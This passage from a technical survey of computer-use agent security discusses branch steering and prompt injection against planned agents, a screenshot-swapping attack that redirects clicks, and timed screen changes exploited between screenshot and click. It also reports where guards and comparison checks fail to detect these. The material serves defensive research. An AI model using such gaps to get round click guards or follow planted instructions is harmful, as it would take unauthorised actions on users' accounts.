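The proxies also cannot establish that a branch's condition is true. If the plan allows the agent to suspend account 418 after reading an old date, the proxies will permit the suspension even if the date is false. COBRA tries to avoid this during planning by asking the user, before the program starts, if their permission depends on something that only an untrusted page can establish.

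Zingrillo and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks that lacked a necessary value. When a simulated user supplied the value, COBRA completed 10 of the 11 without an attack. When the user told it to use the record on file, it completed none and stopped safely every time. No attack succeeded in either case. COBRA gained safety by refusing to act on information in the records, which would be a serious limitation for an agent that manages accounts. A company could avoid the problem by giving the agent the manager's approved list of 60 accounts.

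### COBRA's security results

To test branch steering, Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, which has 101 tasks such as bank transfers and warehouse orders. Of the 74 attacks that all three systems could run, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent, 65 against CaMeL-NOVA and none against COBRA.

COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full benchmark, but 174 of them succeeded when the researchers disabled the protection each one targeted. COBRA also blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 runs without an attack. The researchers designed the benchmark around the protections they had built, so the perfect score is weaker evidence about attacks they did not anticipate. CaMeL-NOVA's result shows that branch steering usually works when a plan contains a suitable branch, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary plans contain one.

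Tests on other researchers' benchmarks help separate the effect of the fixed plan from that of the sitemaps. On OS-Harm, both CaMeL-NOVA and COBRA prevented all 51 attacks, so the fixed plan was enough there. On WASP, COBRA blocked all 14 attacks that misused a permitted website when it had sitemaps, and none of them when it did not. Two other WASP attacks depended on the meaning of free text in a permitted request, and COBRA does not check that meaning.

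A model still sets the limits and can get them wrong. The researchers compared the planner's limits with their own for 30 cases, and 28 were correct. Of the other two, one was too strict and one allowed an operation it should have blocked.

Like other request filters, COBRA's proxies miss hidden effects on the server and actions that a desktop program takes without a web request. Unlike Cellmate, COBRA cannot enforce a limit on a price that appears on the screen but not in the request, and it doesn't limit how many times the agent repeats a permitted request.

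### The cost in completed tasks

Zingrillo and colleagues report that COBRA completed 36 of 86 tasks that it shared with CaMeL-NOVA's evaluation, while CaMeL-NOVA completed 22. Both used UI-TARS as the vision model. This comparison probably overstates the improvement. The 22 matches CaMeL-NOVA's published results for Chrome, VLC and VS Code, which allowed three tries, whereas COBRA had up to five. Those results also cover only 18 of the 23 VS Code tasks in the comparison. COBRA could also use MCP tools, which Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge may have helped.

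Comparing COBRA with unprotected agents gives a better idea of how much the protection reduces performance. In the following test of 361 desktop tasks, every agent had up to five tries, and COBRA restricted web requests only by host.

| Model | Completed without protection | Completed with COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 85 | 133 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 184 | 140 |
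| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 152 | 92 |

UI-TARS made its gain with a much stronger model as planner. When the same model did all the work, COBRA completed 24% fewer tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and 39% fewer with Kimi K2.5. A capable agent therefore completes substantially fewer tasks when it has to plan before seeing the screen.

COBRA can recover part of the loss by writing five plans and combining them into one program with more fallbacks before it starts. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, this raised the number of tasks completed on the first try from 78 to 105 of the 361. It also raised the model cost per task from $0.33 to $0.59, but a console agent benefits more from a better first try than from four retries.

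Much of the difficulty of planning in advance comes from having to plan individual clicks. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, tested Baya, an agent that writes its program using named website operations. Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent with the same operations and a browser, and 55.1% for one with only a browser. In a separate test, none of 84 prompt injections made Baya take an action that helped the attacker. Chow and colleagues did not try to prevent attacks that only change the outcome of planned steps, such as branch steering.

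Baya's advantage was less consistent on the 150 tasks in an online shop's administrative console. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 81.3% of them, compared with 64.7% for the ordinary agent with the same operations. With Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the ordinary agent did better, by 15.3 and 10.6 percentage points. Over the whole benchmark, Baya cost twice as much per task and took 3.8 times as long. The researchers had to define each site's operations by hand and wrote browser scripts for those that the site's API lacked.

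For the dormant-accounts task, a read-only account prevents suspensions and password resets without requiring the agent to plan before it sees the screen. Unlike a read-only account, a fixed plan with no step for sending email or filling in a form prevents a planted instruction from making the agent pass on what it has read. That protection may justify the lost reliability when the console contains sensitive records.

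A company that repeats the audit every month could also avoid much of the loss. It could generate several programs, try them on a copy of the console, and have an administrator review one that works before it runs on the real system. The plan does not depend on what the agent sees, so the company can reuse it until the vendor changes the console.

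## Misread and ambiguous controls

An agent that follows a fixed plan can still misread the screen and press Suspend instead of View. A check on the click may prevent the suspension, but some checks rely on the same kind of screen reading that has just failed.

### Errors of location, choice and meaning

An agent makes a location error when it picks the right control but gives coordinates outside it. For example, it tries to click View for account 417 but clicks slightly too far to the right, on Reset password. Anthropic finds that ordinary buttons and input fields are reliable targets, but that accuracy falls for small ones such as checkboxes, toggles and tray icons. Shrinking a screenshot makes these even smaller. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display is about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 by 720 image. The developer's program can also cause misses if it sends a reduced screenshot and doesn't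 convert the model's coordinates back to the size of the real screen. Every click is then off in the same direction.

In a choice error, the agent accurately clicks a control that the task does not call for. Anthropic's explanations for this include ambiguous instructions and similar elements near the target. Both can occur in the user table, where "click View" could refer to any of 25 buttons on the screen.

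An agent can also press the control it chose but misunderstand what it does. "Apply" might filter the table or save a new setting for every selected account. The effect of "Confirm" depends on the dialog it appears in. An unlabeled icon might archive an account in one console and delete it in another.

Sometimes even a careful reading of the screen would not reveal what a control does. In an example from *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a message through a contact form. The form has a hidden field that directs the message to an attacker. The agent fills in the visible fields and presses Submit, and the attacker receives the message. A confirmation prompt that shows only the word "Submit" does not help, because the user has no reason to refuse.

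### Toggles

Pressing a toggle that is already in the right position does harm. For example, an administrator might ask an agent to make sure sign-in alerts are on for account 417. If they are already on, pressing the switch turns them off.

*See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine agents on 8,184 instructions about toggles, mostly in phone apps. Half the instructions required a click. The other half specified a state the toggle was already in, so the agent should have finished without clicking. Most of the agents, including one based on GPT-5, acted correctly less than half the time. When a click was necessary, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always decided to click but hit the toggle only about 20% of the time, so much of their low score came from clicking in the wrong place. All nine agents also tended to click when the setting was already right.

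Telling agents to check the toggle's state first helped little, but training them on toggle examples raised accuracy by more than 30%. Newer models have since replaced all nine models, and the answer key contained errors. Wu and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that 91% of the recorded states were correct. The results are therefore better evidence that agents tend to click than of today's error rate.

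### Current accuracy in locating controls

Researchers use the term "grounding" for matching an intended control to its position on the screen. The usual hard test is ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 requests. Each pairs a screenshot of professional software with an instruction that identifies one control. The model answers with a point on the screen, and the answer is correct if the point falls inside that control.

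In March, *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) argued that better models would not solve the problem soon, citing ScreenSpot-Pro scores of at most 48.1%. Those scores came from older models, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported much higher scores for current models working without extra tools. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) describes a combination of smaller models that leads the benchmark's official leaderboard, although some general-purpose models not listed there score higher.

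| System | Correct on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% |
| GroundCascade | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% |
| Best system cited by Liu and colleagues | 48.1% |

GPT-6 Astra still misses about one control in 14 on ScreenSpot-Pro. Its error rate on the user table could be lower, because ScreenSpot-Pro contains many tiny icons and View is an ordinary labeled button, or higher, because the table repeats the same three buttons 25 times. The score counts every wrong point equally, so it does not distinguish a near miss from a click on a different control, or measure how often a miss would have changed anything.

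Companies that run a smaller model to save money or keep data in-house should expect many more errors, especially with icons. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL located 35.8% of the icons in office programs and 14.1% of those in computer-aided design programs from a single view. *GroundingPI* (2026) points out that near-perfect results on ScreenSpot-V2, an older and easier test, can hide this weakness.

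### The claim that 56.7% of actions miss

Liu and colleagues also write that 56.7% of agents' actions miss their intended target, citing *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025). That benchmark measures the share of tasks an agent completes, how appropriately it uses tools, and how many steps it takes, but not how often its actions miss their target.

The figure appears to come from their best result for a single model. With tools and a limit of 50 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3% of the tasks and failed the other 56.7%. An agent can fail a task by misunderstanding the request, running out of steps or making one bad click. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 20 steps per task, and it could hardly have completed so many tasks if more than half of its actions had hit the wrong control.

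The error matters because Liu and colleagues use the figure to argue that an attack on an agent's clicks would be indistinguishable from its normal mistakes. If misclicks are much rarer than they assume, a series of clicks on privileged buttons would stand out more in the logs.

### The visual confused deputy

The rest of the paper does not depend on that figure. Liu and colleagues treat a misread screen as a security problem, which they call the visual confused deputy. The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, which held its usage statistics and also the billing records. A user who had no access to that directory told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file. Nothing checked whether the compiler's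 permission should apply to a file the user had chosen.

A computer-use agent gets its permission from the logged-in session and its target from a reading of the screen. If the model perceives the screenshot s′ and outputs the click a = f(s′), a visual confused deputy event occurs when

e_actual ≠ e_perceived

where e_perceived is the control the model meant to press and e_actual is the control at those coordinates on the real display. The two can differ because the model misjudges the position, because someone has altered the screenshot, or because the screen changes before the click arrives.

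This definition covers an agent that clicks Suspend when it meant to click View, but not one that clicks Apply believing that the button only filters the table, because that agent clicked the button it intended to click. Errors about what a control does therefore need a different check from errors about where it is.

Liu and colleagues also demonstrated how altering a screenshot could misdirect an agent's click. They built a security dashboard with the buttons "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials" and swapped the pictures of the two buttons in the screenshot. The swap took eight lines of Python, plus about 30 to find the buttons. A model choosing "Acknowledge Alert" from this image would give the coordinates of the real reset button. In the demonstration, a script rather than a model clicked at those coordinates, and the reset dialog opened. The swap would achieve nothing on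 a console whose server checks permissions if the agent's account could not reset credentials.

### A guard that checks each click

To catch such clicks, Liu and colleagues built a guard that runs outside the agent. It makes two comparisons before each click:

1. It cuts out a square of 100 by 100 pixels around the click and compares it with reference pictures of restricted and permitted controls.
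2. It compares the model's stated reason for the click with examples of dangerous and safe intentions.

If either comparison indicates danger, the guard blocks the click. The two comparisons together take about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, much less time than the model takes to choose an action. The guard has to take its own screenshot of the real display, because a crop from an altered screenshot would show the harmless button.

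The main test used 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro. For each, Liu and colleagues simulated one correct click and three wrong ones, 1,040 clicks in total. A second test had 20 scenarios with plain grey buttons labelled Send, Confirm, Open, Submit or Run. Half the scenarios paired the button with a dangerous reason and half with a safe one.

| Test | Check | Wrong or dangerous clicks blocked (recall) | Correct or safe clicks allowed (specificity) |
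|---|---|---|---|
| 1,040 simulated clicks | Image only | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| 1,040 simulated clicks | Image and stated reason | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| 20 neutral buttons | Image only | 0% | 100% |
| 20 neutral buttons | Stated reason only | 100% | 100% |
| 20 neutral buttons | Image and stated reason | 100% | 100% |

In the main test, the combined guard let through about 98 of the 780 wrong clicks and blocked about 29 of the 260 correct ones. With the neutral buttons, the image check caught nothing, because a grey Confirm button looks the same whatever it confirms.

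The perfect result for stated reasons is little evidence that the check would catch honest mistakes. The dangerous reasons were explicit, such as "Sending stolen API keys to external server", and none of the 20 scenarios paired a harmless reason with a dangerous action. An agent that clicks Suspend when it meant to click View will give a harmless reason, perhaps "Open account 417 to read the last sign-in". If Suspend is also a plain grey button, both checks may approve the click.

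The user table would pose another difficulty for the image check. If all 25 rows fit on a screen 768 pixels high, each is at most about 30 pixels high, so the square around a View button would cover parts of three or four rows and perhaps the neighbouring buttons. An administrator could improve the guard with a smaller square and reference pictures from the console itself. Liu and colleagues' guard judged all eight test clicks correctly on their own dashboard, where the restricted button had a distinctive warning style.

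In a smaller test of 13 scenarios based on the OS-Harm benchmark, the guard blocked all seven harmful clicks and two of the six safe ones. Only one of the seven was a click the agent didn't intend; it meant to click Cancel but hit Install Now. The guard blocked the other six because the controls looked dangerous, although in several cases the user had asked for exactly that action.

### Expected unwanted changes per run

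An illustrative calculation shows how much such a guard could help during an audit. Suppose an agent makes 200 clicks and misplaces 2% of them, and a tenth of the misplaced clicks land on a control that changes something. Without a guard, the expected number of unwanted changes is

200 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.4

With the guard's 87.4% recall, 12.6% of these clicks still get through:

0.4 × (1 − 0.874) ≈ 0.05

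The guard also blocks 11.2% of the 196 correct clicks, which is about 22.

| Per run of 200 clicks | No guard | Guard | Working read-only account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted changes | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Correct clicks blocked | 0 | 22 | 0 |

So the company would go from about two unwanted changes in every five runs to one in every 20 runs. A full audit with 400 clicks on View would double every number in the table.

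The 2% and the tenth are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that a wrong click takes effect without a confirmation dialog, that the agent doesn't repeat a blocked click until one gets through, and that the guard performs as well on this console's dangerous buttons as on the mixture of wrong clicks in the test. If the dangerous buttons look like all the others, recall could be close to zero, which would leave the expected number near 0.4. The zero for the read-only account depends on the server checking every operation that could change something.

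These are averages, so they hold even if errors cluster, but a cluster can make a single run much worse. For example, a program that fails to convert coordinates could shift every click by one button, and the agent might then reset the password in every row of the table.

In a typical run, the guard would block 22 correct clicks and three or four misplaced ones. On average, only 0.35 of these clicks would have changed anything, so a person reviewing the alerts would see about 73 for each unwanted change prevented, and would probably soon approve them without looking closely. If the program instead skipped every blocked click, the list would have no sign-in date for many of the accounts.

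### Rules that depend on reading the screen

If the agent doesn't know which button is Suspend, an instruction never to press it can fail, and so can a confirmation prompt based on the model's description of the click. The guard uses a separate model to examine the click, so it can catch errors the agent's model missed. But the guard also has to interpret an image, and a control that looks harmless can mislead both models.

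A read-only account does not have this weakness, because the server checks the request and never interprets the screen. A filter on web requests also avoids it if the filter recognises the request and its rule doesn't use a value read from the page.

Better grounding still helps an agent with a read-only account open the right records with fewer wasted clicks. But the safety of the accounts it views no longer depends on whether the model locates 92.7% or 99.9% of controls correctly.

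### False reports from a read-only agent

An agent with read-only access can still list active accounts as dormant by misreading dates. Suppose the owner of account 418 signed in yesterday. The agent could list the account as dormant because it reads the date from the row above, mistakes 2026 for 2025, or interprets 03/12/2026 as 12 March instead of 3 December. If a script then suspends every account on the list, the owner can't sign in.

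Even a low error rate can produce such a case. If 340 of the 400 accounts are active and the agent misclassifies one active account in 200, the list will contain 1.7 active accounts on average.

Current models are not accurate enough for a company to ignore the risk of misreading. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model scored 89.3%, with partial credit, on an offline set of OSWorld 2.1 tasks, and 73.4% on Chartography, a test of chart reading without tools. A printed date is much easier to read than a chart, but some consoles show a user's activity only as a graph.

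The remedies for misreading are therefore still useful when the server blocks every change, because they also make the report more reliable. They serve different purposes, and some can introduce new errors.

### Zooming in

Enlarging part of the screen helps mainly with small controls and small text. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect*, closer inspection raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on office icons from 35.8% to 67.9%. In Phoulady and Phoulady's test, a second look at an enlarged area raised the stronger model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 73.69% to 82.67%.

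The second look corrected 184 wrong answers but made 42 correct ones wrong. An enlarged area can leave out the toolbar or panel that identifies the control. In the user table, a close view of the three buttons would cut off the name at the left of the row, so the agent could read "View" correctly but open the wrong account. The enlarged area should cover the whole row.

Developers can also enlarge the controls, for example by increasing the browser's zoom level. Anthropic reports that even a modest increase improves reliability disproportionately.

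### Reading names and form fields

An agent that selects buttons from the accessibility tree, where a page has one, avoids most location errors. The tree can also identify an icon that has no visible label, if the page's developer gave it a name, but it does not indicate what a button named "Apply" will do.

To find out what an ambiguous control does, software has to examine details that the interface doesn't display. In the contact-form example, the Verifiable Action Card reads the form's fields, finds the hidden recipient, and detects that the user never mentioned that address. It then shows the user the address in a prompt that defaults to refusal. The user still has to read the prompt, but it now contains the information needed to decide.

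For a console the company uses regularly, an administrator can find out in advance what many of the ambiguous controls do. For example, the administrator can press Apply on a test account and record the web request to see whether the button only filters the table or also saves a setting. The administrator can then explain the button in the agent's prompt and block the request if the task doesn't need it.

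### Checking stored results

What an application displays can differ from what it has stored, so the agent in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* reads saved files back from disk instead of judging them from a screenshot. After each successful click or keystroke aimed at a particular window, its program waits 0.8 seconds and returns a new screenshot of that window, with a mark showing only that the input arrived. The model has to judge from the screenshot whether the action had the intended effect.

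The evidence for the pictures and marks is thin. Without them, the agent lost 2 of 49 tasks, but the developers could not trace either loss to a missing check. In that test the agent could still read saved files, so the result does not measure the value of checking stored data.

The most useful check on the dormant-accounts list comes just before the suspensions. The script that suspends the accounts can look up each one's last sign-in on the server and skip any used in the past 90 days. This protects the owner of account 418 whatever caused the agent's mistake. It won't find dormant accounts that the agent left off the list, but those can wait until the next audit, whereas a wrongly suspended user is locked out immediately. If the script can't get the dates from the server, a person can open the 60 listed accounts to check them, which is far less work than opening all 400.

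### Stopping when unsure

An agent can also decline to click when its reading seems unreliable, such as when two views of the same screen give different positions for a control. In Phoulady and Phoulady's ScreenSpot-Pro test, the positions from the full screen and the enlarged area agreed closely for 1,191 requests, and 9.8% of the enlarged-view answers to those requests were wrong. For the other 390 requests, 40.3% of the enlarged-view answers were wrong. Stopping at every disagreement would have avoided more than half of the errors but also blocked 233 correct answers.

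Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, set the stopping point more systematically. They ask a model for the same position ten times, with some randomness, and measure how widely the answers spread. If the screen shows two identical exit buttons, for example, the answers may split between them. They then use examples with known answers to choose a threshold τ for the uncertainty u, such that

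Pr[Pr(wrong | u ≤ τ) ≤ α] ≥ 1 − δ

The share of wrong clicks among those the system accepts is at most α, with confidence of at least 1 − δ. The system passes the remaining clicks to a stronger model or declines to make them.

The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the chosen limit. In the paper's leading example, the limit (α) is 0.34, so up to about a third of the accepted clicks could be wrong. To establish a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, a company would need about 300 accepted examples with no errors, or more if any were wrong. The examples would also have to resemble the console where the agent will work.

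Newer models are better at asking for help. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome and waiting for a reply before consequential decisions. This helps when the model recognises that "Apply" is ambiguous. But an agent that consistently mistakes the wrong row for the right one will see no reason to ask, and repeated readings will produce the same error.

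## Screens that change before the click arrives

Suppose an agent working in an administrator's session is suspending the 60 approved accounts. It takes a screenshot, finds account 417 and correctly gives the coordinates of that row's Suspend button. While the model is working, another administrator adds a user whose name comes earlier in the alphabet. The table refreshes, and every row below the new one moves down. The click lands on the Suspend button for account 416, whose owner signed in this morning.

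This click involved no mistake by the model, unlike a wrong click on an unchanged screen. If the agent had been aiming for View, it would have opened 416's details page and might have recorded that date under 417's name.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The classic case involves files, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Atomicity for Agents*. A program checks that it may open the file with a certain name, and before it does so, someone makes the name point to a different file. Coordinates are just as unreliable as a reference to an account. If s_c is the page when the agent looks and s_u the page when its action a arrives, the action goes astray when

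Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

where Bind(a, s) is the element or value that the action refers to on page s.

Microsoft researchers Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) had described the weakness in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, noting that agents generally plan from a static view of the screen and then act without checking it again.

### The delay between screenshot and click

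Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. The action came an average of 6.51 seconds after the screenshot, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. With so few tasks, the true average could plausibly be about 4 to 9 seconds. Most of the delay comes from the model interpreting the image and choosing an action, so the delay depends on the model. In a later test with Qwen3.6-plus, one click came 35.2 seconds after the screenshot.

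A delay of a few seconds per click adds up over a long job. Suppose the rows of the user table move once an hour on average, at random times. Over 400 clicks with a delay of 6.51 seconds each, there are about 43 minutes in which a move can misdirect a click. The expected number of misdirected clicks is 400 × 6.51 / 3,600 ≈ 0.72, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.72), or about 51%.

Phones have the same problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested six Android agents on 15 tasks in which an attacker tried to redirect the agent's next action, for example to uninstall an app. The attack worked against every agent on at least 10 of the 15 tasks.

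### Several actions from one screenshot

Batch actions make the delay longer. If the model takes R seconds to respond and the i-th action in its batch takes dᵢ seconds to run, the j-th action happens

Δⱼ = R + d₁ + … + dⱼ₋₁

seconds after the screenshot. With a response time of 6.5 seconds and one second per action, the fifth action comes 10.5 seconds after the model's last view of the screen. A single `wait` action in Anthropic's toolset can add up to 300 seconds.

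A screenshot in the middle of a batch doesn't help, because the model receives the results only after the whole batch has run. OpenAI's sample code skips any screenshot request inside a batch and captures the screen once at the end.

The batch can also move its own targets, even if no other administrator changes anything. Suppose the table shows only active accounts, and the agent plans three suspensions from one screenshot. When the first suspended account disappears from the table, every row below it moves up, so the next click lands one row too low.

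Developers can set Anthropic's `disable_parallel_tool_use` option to limit the model to one action per turn. The agent then gets a new screenshot after each suspension, but the model must still generate at least one response between the screenshot and the next click. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write code to operate the interface. A script can run a long loop of clicks without showing the model the screen, but it can also find the row for account 417 on the live page just before each click, which takes far less time than asking the model.

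### Interference on a desktop

Xu tested what happens when an attacker deliberately exploits the delay. The attacker could already run programs in the user's desktop session but could not alter the agent or its connection to the model. In each trial, the screen changed one second after the screenshot.

The defence takes a new screenshot immediately before each click and makes three comparisons with the state the model saw:

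1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click. If the structural similarity of the two images, which is 1 for identical images, is below 0.92, it cancels the click.
2. It compares the rest of the screen and cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
3. It compares the lists of open windows and cancels the click if a new window has a suspicious word such as "security" or "alert" in its title.

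The checks take less than 0.1 seconds in total. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Effect of the interference | Clicks redirected without the defence | Trials stopped by the defence |
|---|---|---|
| A notice or window covers part or all of the screen | 30 of 135 | 135 of 135 |
| A window that was not visible in the screenshot appears over the target | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| The button looks the same but submits the form to the attacker | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

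The defence stopped all 180 trials in the first two rows. But in 90 of these, the interference was a small notice or dialog that had redirected no clicks when the defence was off. The defence compares images, so it cannot detect a change that leaves every pixel the same. Its single stop in the last row apparently came from an unrelated animation.

Each row covers only three tasks, repeated many times, so the results are weak evidence about other applications. The attack also assumes that the attacker can run programs in an administrator's session, and someone with that access may have simpler ways to suspend accounts than waiting for an agent to click.

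Xu reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker. At the 95% confidence level, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%, which would mean about 40 wrongly cancelled clicks in an audit with 400.

The first comparison would probably miss the innocent table shift, because all 25 rows have the same three buttons and the square around Suspend can look almost identical after the rows move. The second comparison would probably catch it, because the names and email addresses change. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the 0.2% limit is about 4,100 pixels, the area of a square 64 pixels wide.

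### Layout, data and expiry

Jiang and colleagues studied changes that web pages make themselves. Their attacker controls only a website the agent visits, but many ordinary sites change in the same way without bad intent. They tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases covering three types of change. Nine cases used pages they had built, and five used real sites.

| Type of change | Example | Runs in which the agent acted on the old state |
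|---|---|---|
| Layout | A carousel moves on, and the click opens a different advertisement | 35 of 50 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 before the agent buys it, although the user's limit is $600 | 70 of 70 |
| Expiry | A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it | 20 of 20 |

Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use resisted every layout change because they select page elements instead of coordinates. Their clicks still land on an element if it moves, but usually fail if it disappears. The other seven agents failed all 14 cases.

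These numbers do not show how often pages normally change during the delay, because the researchers timed the changes on their own pages to fall within it. Two of the real-site cases were close to impossible, because the agent had to give the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, which changes every few seconds, and an outdated answer counted as a failure. Another case, in which several people edited the same Google spreadsheet and the agent's entry could conflict with someone else's, is closer to a console with several administrators.

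Element references protect the agent only if the developer's program manages them properly. Anthropic warns that its API cannot detect an outdated reference, and tells developers not to renumber references already given to the model until the tab loads another page. Some pages also reuse row elements when a table refreshes and fill them with different accounts. A reference to 417's Suspend button could then still work but suspend someone else. Before clicking, the program should confirm that the row still contains the number 417.

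### Watching the page while the model thinks

To close most of the gap, Jiang and colleagues have the browser record changes to the page while the model is choosing an action. These include new or removed elements, changed text, changed attributes such as a link's destination, and visible elements that change size. If the browser has recorded any change by the time the action is due, the program cancels the action and alerts the user.

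They added this check to an OpenAI sample agent that had failed every case and ran each case ten times. With the check, the agent never acted on an old state. A warning about page updates in the system prompt made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. The test counted a cancelled action as a success for the defence, so it does not show how many tasks the agent could still finish.

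About 0.13 seconds remain between the check and the click. For the table that shifts once an hour, the check would lower the chance of at least one misdirected click in 400 from 51% to about 1.4%, if the browser reported every shift. An attacker could still try to time a change to fall within the remaining gap. If the model's response time is spread evenly between 10 and 15 seconds, the best-timed change succeeds with probability 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In two tests of 1,000 attempts each, the researchers' attacks succeeded twice in one and three times in the other.

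Busy pages are harder to handle because a program that cancels every click after any change may never click. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested Xu's check on 49 tasks with live dashboards, carousels and games. Agents completed 33.3% of the tasks with the check and 39.5% without it. They attribute the drop to harmless refreshes that the check wrongly flagged as relevant changes.

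Their alternative, NightWatch, uses a small model to watch the screen continuously. It can interrupt the main model when a dialog or error appears, or cancel a click whose target has changed. In a colour-matching game, for example, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds before the click, so NightWatch cancelled the click. With NightWatch, agents completed 44.2% of the tasks. These success rates each varied by four or five percentage points between runs, so the differences are only modest evidence.

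On 100 ordinary desktop tasks, 17.4% of the unprotected agent's steps relied on an outdated screen, compared with 12.2% with Xu's check and 8.3% with NightWatch. Many of these steps must have been harmless or easy to correct, because the unprotected agent still completed 66.3% of the tasks. But even 8.3% is far too high for a rule that is supposed to exclude an action.

### Rules checked against an old screen

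A delay between the screenshot and the click can defeat an exclusion rule even when the program applies it correctly. Suppose the developer's program allows clicks on View and refuses clicks on the other two buttons, using the agent's last screenshot to identify the button. Another administrator then deletes the user with the longest email address. The email column becomes narrower, the buttons move to the left, and Reset password is now where View was. The program approves the click because the old screenshot shows View at that position, and the browser resets a password.

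Asking a person for approval lengthens the delay, since the click has to wait for an answer. OpenAI's sample code allows for this by running its permission check twice, once before approving the action and again just before clicking, in case the page has changed in between. The check finds the permitted control on the live page and tests whether the click falls inside it. A filter on web requests would still block the password reset.

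But a filter can't detect that a permitted request names the wrong account, and a condition based on the page can be out of date. Suppose the agent may suspend an account only if it is dormant. If the owner of account 417 signs in after the agent opens the details page, and the page doesn't refresh, it will still show the account as dormant when the agent presses Suspend. Comparing screenshots or page elements can't reveal this, because nothing in the browser has changed.

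*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such silent changes. In one task, an agent booked a clinic appointment, and the session's location changed after the agent had read it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 cases. It booked correctly in 2 when given a reminder to check the record and a link to it, and in 15 when the booking page displayed the current location before the final step.

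Opus 5 did much better at approving insurance claims after a change in the reimbursement limit, getting 10 of 10 right without extra help. The task's instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted the model to look again. Claude Sonnet 5 got only 1 of 10 right on the same task, but 9 of 10 when the page showed the current policy.

For suspensions, a confirmation dialog could similarly fetch the last sign-in date from the server and display it. The agent would have to open and confirm the dialog in separate turns, and the owner could still sign in during the few seconds between them.

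### Version checks by the server

The server can remove this last gap by testing the condition and making the change in one step. RFC 9110, the HTTP standard, provides for this with conditional requests. When the browser loads an account, the server also sends an entity tag, a label for the current version of the record. The browser returns the tag with any change it requests:

```http
PATCH /users/417
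If-Match: "v7"

{ "status": "suspended" }
```

An agent can send a PATCH request, which changes part of a record, to suspend an account only if the account is still at version 7. If the record has changed since then, the server must not carry out the request, and it can answer with status 412, "Precondition Failed". The agent then has to read the account again.

The console's developers have to build this in, because an agent that clicks a button cannot add a tag to the request. They also have to count a sign-in as a new version, as with the commit-time checks that Zhu and Wang propose for all routes. The page must send the tag from the version the agent read. If the page quietly refreshes from version 7 to version 8, the server will accept the request even though the agent never read version 8.

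A version check also doesn't catch the table shift. When the click meant for 417 lands on 416's button, the page sends a request for account 416 with 416's current tag. The tag matches, so the server suspends the wrong account.

A rule in the database can handle both cases if it tests the condition itself:

```sql
UPDATE accounts
SET status = 'suspended'
WHERE id = 416
  AND last_sign_in < CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '90 days';
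```

The owner of 416 signed in this morning, so the statement finds no matching account and changes nothing.

| What happens before the click takes effect | Screen comparison | Version check | Condition in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rows move, and the click reaches active account 416 | Probably blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| The owner of 417 signs in, but the page does not update | Allows | Blocks, if a sign-in counts as a change | Blocks |
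| An unrelated notice appears | May block needlessly | Allows | Allows |

Jiang and colleagues suggest applying the same idea in the browser. An agent would submit a click with a precondition, such as the identity of the target element, and the browser would perform the click only if the precondition still held. Alternatively, the browser could briefly freeze the part of the page around the target. Current browsers offer no general way to do either.

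### Reading a table that keeps changing

If the dormant-accounts agent has a working read-only account, a shifted table cannot cause it to suspend an account or reset a password, so no one has to measure the delay or make sure the click arrives before the table changes. But the agent can still read the wrong account or miss one.

An agent that opens 416 instead of 417 can avoid recording the wrong date by taking the name, account number and date all from the details page, not the table. Turning pages causes a less obvious problem. Suppose someone deletes an account on page 1 of the table while the agent is working through page 3. The first account on page 4 moves to the end of page 3, which the agent has already loaded, so the agent turns to page 4 without ever opening that account. If someone adds an account on page 1 instead, the agent sees one account twice.

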